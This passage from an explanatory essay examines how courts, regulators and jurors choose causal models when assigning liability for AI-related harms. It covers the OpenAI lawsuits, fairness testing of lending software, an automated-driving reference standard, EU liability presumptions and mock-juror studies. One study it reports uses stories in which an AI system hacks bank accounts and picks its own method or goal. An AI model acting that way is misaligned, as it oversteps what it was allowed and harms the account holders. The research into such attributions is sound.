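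No court had decided between the two accounts of Adam's death by the start of December 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) joined the case to 11 others in February, over the opposition of Adam's father, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more families or individuals sued in October and that their lawyers expected those cases to join the same proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on December 1 that the litigation in San Francisco was continuing.

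Joining the cases lets one judge deal with shared questions, such as whether the chatbot's design can make users dependent on it. The judge or jury would still have to decide what the chatbot did to each person. Bernard and Hendrix count nine state attorneys general suing OpenAI over similar concerns in their own courts, so several courts could choose different models of the same product. The main charge in the eight newest state suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. A state may be able to prove that without establishing what would have happened to any one user.

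### What each candidate knows and wants

At least five kinds of people could choose the causal model, and each has a different claim to do so.

| Who chooses | Best case | Knowledge | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can rerun the system and test explanations quickly | The software and its logs, but little about users' lives | Wants to avoid liability |
| Independent auditor | Can compare many models by the same method | Causal methods, but often only the records the developer provides | No direct stake, but the developer may be paying |
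| Regulator | Can set one public rule before a dispute begins | Practices across an industry, but few details of each case | Serves the public, but faces political and industry pressure |
| Court | Hears both sides and can order them to disclose evidence | One case in depth, with help from experts | None, if the judge and jury are impartial |
| People affected | Know about causes that the records leave out | Their own circumstances, but rarely the software | Want compensation or a better decision |

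Knowing the software best doesn't qualify a developer to choose the baseline. Waymo had the data to calculate how its car braked in Santa Monica, but how fast a careful driver should approach a school depends on what the public can expect of drivers.

An independent auditor can run the checks described earlier across several models, but may still lack facts about the setting. In Valério and colleagues' simulated audit, the verdict depended on which arrows the auditor ruled out, and an honest auditor who knew nothing about the setting could have ruled out the wrong ones.

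The people affected sometimes have that knowledge. In the benefits agency's case, claimants and caseworkers might know that reviews often uncover underpayments, which would be a reason to take model B seriously. In *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020), Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues proposed a way to collect such knowledge. People likely to be affected by a system help draw diagrams of causes and feedback loops while developers are still deciding what problem it should solve. The paper makes a good case for asking these people earlier, but it doesn't establish that their diagrams give more accurate counterfactuals.

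Personal experience also has limits. Maria knows better than the agency why she fell behind on her rent, but she never saw what would have happened without the flag. Affected people may also disagree. A borrower whom a bank rejected and one who pays higher interest because others default could want different models.

It therefore makes sense to let different parties choose different parts of the model. Anyone with relevant knowledge should be able to propose or challenge a causal arrow, since arrows are claims about the world. Baselines and acceptable influences are largely matters of policy, so a public body can set them in advance and apply them to everyone. Neither approach will reveal an unobservable coupling, so courts also need a rule for cases where it remains unknown.

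### Which variables a lender may use

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, propose such a division for bank loans:

1. The regulator lists sensitive variables, such as gender and religion, and draws a causal graph that includes them. Anything in the graph that causes a sensitive variable also counts as sensitive, so an applicant's parents' religion joins the list.
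2. The bank builds its software. It tells the regulator what the inputs are and how it obtains them, and lets the regulator see the decision for any set of inputs. It can keep the rest secret.
3. The bank asks the regulator to allow certain variables that are correlated with sensitive ones, such as salary. It has to show a "business necessity", for example that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending.
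4. The regulator holds the allowed variables fixed and changes the sensitive ones. The software passes only if no applicant's decision changes.

The tax example shows how much depends on the third step. The original software flags everyone with an income below 0.8, and the corrected version lowers that threshold to 0.6 only for immigrants.

| Software | Income is not an allowed variable | Income is an allowed variable |
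|---|---|---|
| Same threshold for everyone | Fails | Passes |
| Lower threshold for immigrants | Passes | Fails |

If income is allowed, the regulator compares a local and an immigrant who both earn 0.7. The original software flags both, but the corrected version flags only the local. Allowing this one variable therefore reverses both verdicts, although the causal model and the data stay the same.

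Allowing a variable can also make a causal dispute irrelevant. The two COMPAS audits differed on whether race affects a defendant's criminal record. If a regulator allowed criminal record, the test would hold it fixed, and nobody would need to know what caused it. The test would be easier to run, but an injustice that shaped people's records would not affect the verdict.

A bank could try to get around the rules with a proxy, an input that reveals a sensitive variable. Some proxies are not effects of the sensitive variable in the bank's own model. For example, software might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates, and treat this as just another input. Chockler and Halpern therefore have the regulator check how much the inputs that are not allowed reveal, both alone and in combination with the allowed ones. For the combination, the requirement is

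|P(X = x | A = a) − P(X = x | Y = y, A = a)| / sd(X) < ε

Here X is a sensitive variable, A stands for the allowed variables, and Y stands for those that are not allowed. The standard deviation of X is sd(X), and the regulator sets the threshold ε.

They give the example of pet ownership, which could be equally common among men and women and still help to identify an applicant's gender. Suppose a bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants. Fifty of the men have pets and high salaries, and the other 50 have neither. Among the women, pets and salaries are unrelated, so 25 have both, 25 have neither, 25 have only a pet and 25 have only a high salary. Half of the pet owners are women, and so are half of the high earners. But every high earner without a pet is a woman, so learning that a high earner has no pet raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 0.5 to 1. The standard deviation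 is 0.5, so the left side of the inequality is 1, and pet ownership would fail the check at any reasonable threshold.

The check has practical limits. The regulator can't test combinations that few applicants have, and the bank's applicants may differ from the population, a problem that Fawkes and colleagues found in many fairness datasets. In the worst case, deciding fairness exactly takes too much computation to be feasible, though Chockler and Halpern expect it to be manageable in practice.

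Deciding what counts as a necessity is harder. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example from legal scholarship in which a state government hiring budget analysts prefers graduates of prestigious universities because such graduates have done best in the past. This preference disadvantages African-American applicants. Past performance supports allowing the use of university rank, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy would justify the disadvantage. Chockler and Halpern still think the regulator should decide, perhaps after hearing from interested parties. They expect groups that disagree to challenge the list in court, and a public list at least gives those groups something specific to challenge.

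### A prescribed driver

Regulators can also prescribe the baseline. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, includes a model of a competent and careful human driver. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared. If a driver with these reactions would have hit the other car, the crash counts as unavoidable.

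Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car travelling at a steady 40 km/h moves into its lane. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the reference driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by a further 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 10 metres. The next table repeats the calculation for two other drivers.

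| Reference driver | Speed when the other car cuts in | Delay before braking | Gap needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulation's driver | 60 km/h | 1.15 seconds | 10.0 metres |
| A driver who reacts half a second sooner | 60 km/h | 0.65 seconds | 7.2 metres |
| The regulation's driver, after slowing down in advance | 50 km/h | 1.15 seconds | 4.4 metres |

If the gap was 8 metres, the crash was unavoidable for the first driver and avoidable for the other two. A prescribed driver makes the verdict predictable, because both sides can put the same measurements into the same formula. It also removes the need to guess what a particular human would have done. But it means the regulator has decided how alert and cautious a driver must be. Koopman's objection to Waymo's model would also apply to a regulation that takes the approach speed as given.

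A human standard may also excuse software that could have done better. Waymo reported in 2022 that in simulations of fatal crashes in Arizona, NIEON, its model of an attentive human driver, avoided 62.5% of the collisions and its own software avoided 75%. In at least one crash in eight, then, the software avoided a collision that NIEON did not. If a later version of the software failed in one of those crashes, a regulator who compared it with NIEON would excuse it, but one who compared it with the earlier version would not. Regulators could raise the standard as the technology improves, but they would then treat identical crashes differently from one year to the next.

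### When the evidence runs out

Courts have to decide a case even when several models fit the evidence. They use a burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains uncertain, and a standard of proof, which determines how certain the court has to be. In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

The trial of work schedules put the chance that Sam would have avoided his back injury under a manager between 33% and 100%. Because the chance could be below or above one half, Sam loses if he has to prove that the AI system probably made the difference, and the company loses if it has to prove that the system probably didn't. The burden of proof can therefore decide the case without anyone choosing a coupling.

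Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when the usual rule gives an unacceptable result. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man. A shot injured his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it had come from. Each hunter was 50% likely to have fired it, so the man could not show that either one probably had, although one of them certainly had. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he was not responsible. Neither could, so both were liable. The same reasoning could help someone injured by one of two carelessly deployed AI agents when the logs don't show which one caused the injury. However, the rule makes at least one party pay for an injury it may not have caused.

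A legislature can move the burden in advance with a presumption, which tells the court to accept a fact unless the other side disproves it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, contains several. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Article 10 eases this in two ways that bear on causation:

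- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely, the court must presume the link. The same rule can apply to the defect itself.

The court must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence the court ordered it to produce. That presumption covers only the defect, so the claimant still has to establish causation another way. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

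Suppose Sam worked in the EU, a court found the scheduling system defective because it overloaded workers, and back injuries are typical of overloading. The court would presume that the defect caused Sam's injury. If the manufacturer then had to show that Sam would probably have been injured anyway, the trial results alone would not be enough. The manufacturer would also need evidence about which workers the system protects and which it harms, and the manufacturer can collect that evidence more easily than Sam can.

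The presumption for complex cases gives the court more discretion. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, and how likely a causal link seems may depend on the model in dispute. A claimant who can establish only the range of 33% to 100% could still lose if the judge assumes that the system never prevents an injury.

The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The proposal would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage, which is the main dispute in a case like the Raines'. The proposal would therefore have given claimants the least help on the point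 with the weakest evidence. Fault claims remain subject to each country's own rules.

Presumptions work well when the party that has to rebut them holds the evidence, because they give companies a reason to keep good records. They work less well when nobody could have the evidence. A chatbot company can log every message, but neither the company nor the family can observe how a user who died would otherwise have lived.

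### How lay people assign cause and fault

Jurors bring their own ideas about causes, and two experiments from 2026 suggest what those ideas are when AI is involved. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in the UK and US short stories in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts and took money. In one version, the user told the system to hack the accounts. In another, the user asked it only to make money, and the system chose the method. In a third, the system chose both the goal and the method. About 160 people each read one version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

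| Version | As a cause (AI, user) | Blame (AI, user) | Likelihood of the same outcome without the AI, and without the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62, 82 | 47, 87 | No significant difference |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 80, 51 | 74, 50 | 19, 41 |
| AI chose both | 78, 48 | 73, 49 | 29, 48 |

In the first version, people considered the user much more of a cause than the AI, although they thought removing either would have made about the same difference. Their idea of a cause therefore includes more than the "but for" test. In the second version, the AI started hacking because a user had asked it for money, yet people on average rated the likelihood that the theft would have happened without the user at 41 out of 100. They may have imagined another user making the same request, or the AI acting on its own. A court that asked them only for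 a verdict would not learn which alternative they had in mind.

In later experiments in the series, the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and people rated the human as more of a cause than the AI for doing the same thing. When the researchers added the developer to the story, people rated the developer as highly causal and lowered their ratings for the user, but not for the AI. When the AI was split into a language model and an agentic component, people rated the agentic component as more causal. A lawyer could therefore change how jurors see the user's role by mentioning the developer.

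In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people blame an AI system that can't legally be at fault. They asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors, each in two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system, and the system. The researchers then told them that the system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

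Of the participants who passed the checks on both cases, 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. Three participants who judged the leaked manuscript case started with identical figures but moved the AI's share in different ways. The last column is based on a $100,000 loss and the common rule that a victim's compensation falls in proportion to the victim's own fault.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim's compensation |
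|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| One participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | | $90,000 |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | | $88,000 |
| A third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | | $75,000 |

How often this shift left the victim or the user with too large a share depends on another baseline. If the company should take over the AI's whole share, the victim or the user wrongly received some of it in 71 of 97 allocations (73%). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, the victim and the user together received too much in 26 of 95 (27%). Nguyen and colleagues discuss arguments for the first baseline, including that employers usually have to answer for their employees' mistakes, but don't commit to it.

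They suggest making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim can collect the full compensation from whichever can pay. This would help when jurors shift fault to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim. In 23 of the 97 allocations, jurors shifted fault to the victim alone.

Jurors' intuitions were more consistent about which party was more at fault than about how much fault each party had. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had helped to cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When one party had more of these features than another, participants assigned it at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When two parties had the same features, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time.

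Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory and do not recommend that courts follow common intuition. Courts do have some reason to follow it on some questions, because legal ideas of causation draw on common sense and a verdict that most people find absurd will be hard to defend. Ordinary people are also as entitled as experts to say what care a company owes to a vulnerable teenager, or whether a driver should slow down near a school. But intuition is not evidence about hidden facts. If most people believe that a review never helps a claimant, that doesn't make model A true of Maria. People's ratings also change with how a story divides an AI system into parts, so a court that relies on intuition should first check that the division is fair to both sides.

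### Rules for submitting a model

Whoever chooses the model, procedural rules, such as fixing it before calculating the result, can make it harder to pick one for the sake of its verdict. The last stage of the mock-juror experiment gives some evidence on whether such rules are needed. Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants legal rules with a threshold, such as one that denies any compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault, and taught the others rules without thresholds. Everyone then divided the fault again, while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

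Few people changed their findings enough to cross a threshold. Among those who learned about one, 10 of 258 allocations crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among the others. Together, the threshold rules increased the share of findings on the victim's side of the threshold by about 4 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 7.6). No single rule had a clear effect, and in some cases most participants started too far from the threshold to be tempted to cross it.

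The reasons people gave are more worrying than the numbers. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it could have to pay for everything, and justified this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe. The story neither stated nor implied that. Another dropped the victim's fault from 20% to 0 after reconsidering what the victim could have foreseen. No participant who crossed a threshold and gave a reason mentioned the money. Some may have sincerely changed their minds, but a judge reading only the final explanation could not have told which ones had.

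These jurors had nothing to gain, whereas a company facing a large claim has a much stronger motive to revise its assumptions. The low rate of crossing is therefore weak evidence that parties to a lawsuit would behave as well. Fixing the model early would stop them from adding a convenient fact at the end, but they could still choose a model whose verdict they can predict. For example, the tax auditor who removes the arrow from nationality to income knows that software using only income will pass. The rule must also allow changes when new evidence appears, provided the party records what changed and why.

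A second safeguard is to require everyone to disclose the models they considered and rejected. In Valério and colleagues' simulation, a developer could truthfully report only the restriction under which almost nobody's prediction changed. A reader who also saw the other four results would recognize that this result depended on the choice of restriction. Disclosure takes little effort when the analyses already exist, but parties may avoid running an analysis they would have to reveal, or hide an awkward result among dozens of trivial ones. It would also conflict with some existing practice, such as American federal courts' general protection of draft expert witness reports from disclosure.

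Letting opponents submit their own models deals with both problems, because they have a strong incentive to look for the model that was left out. This works only if they can test their models on the same evidence. A family suing a chatbot company would need the full logs, the version of the system that produced them and enough computing power to rerun it. A court could require the company to provide controlled access, much as Chockler and Halpern suggest that a bank let the regulator test its software without revealing how the software works. Otherwise, the right to submit a rival model will mostly benefit parties that can afford to build one.

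The court could then require each model to fit the shared evidence and ask both sides to identify the assumption that makes their verdicts differ. De Lara's method of separating evidence from choice makes this possible in cases like Alice's. Alice is the patient who did badly on dose 4, and the only open question is r, the correlation between her results at doses 4 and 6. With a recovery threshold of 8, she would more likely than not have recovered at dose 6 if r is below 0.62, and stayed ill if r is above it. The lawyers would then only need to argue about whether her illness is stable enough to put r above 0.62. If neither side can show whether it is, the court would decide the case on the burden of proof.
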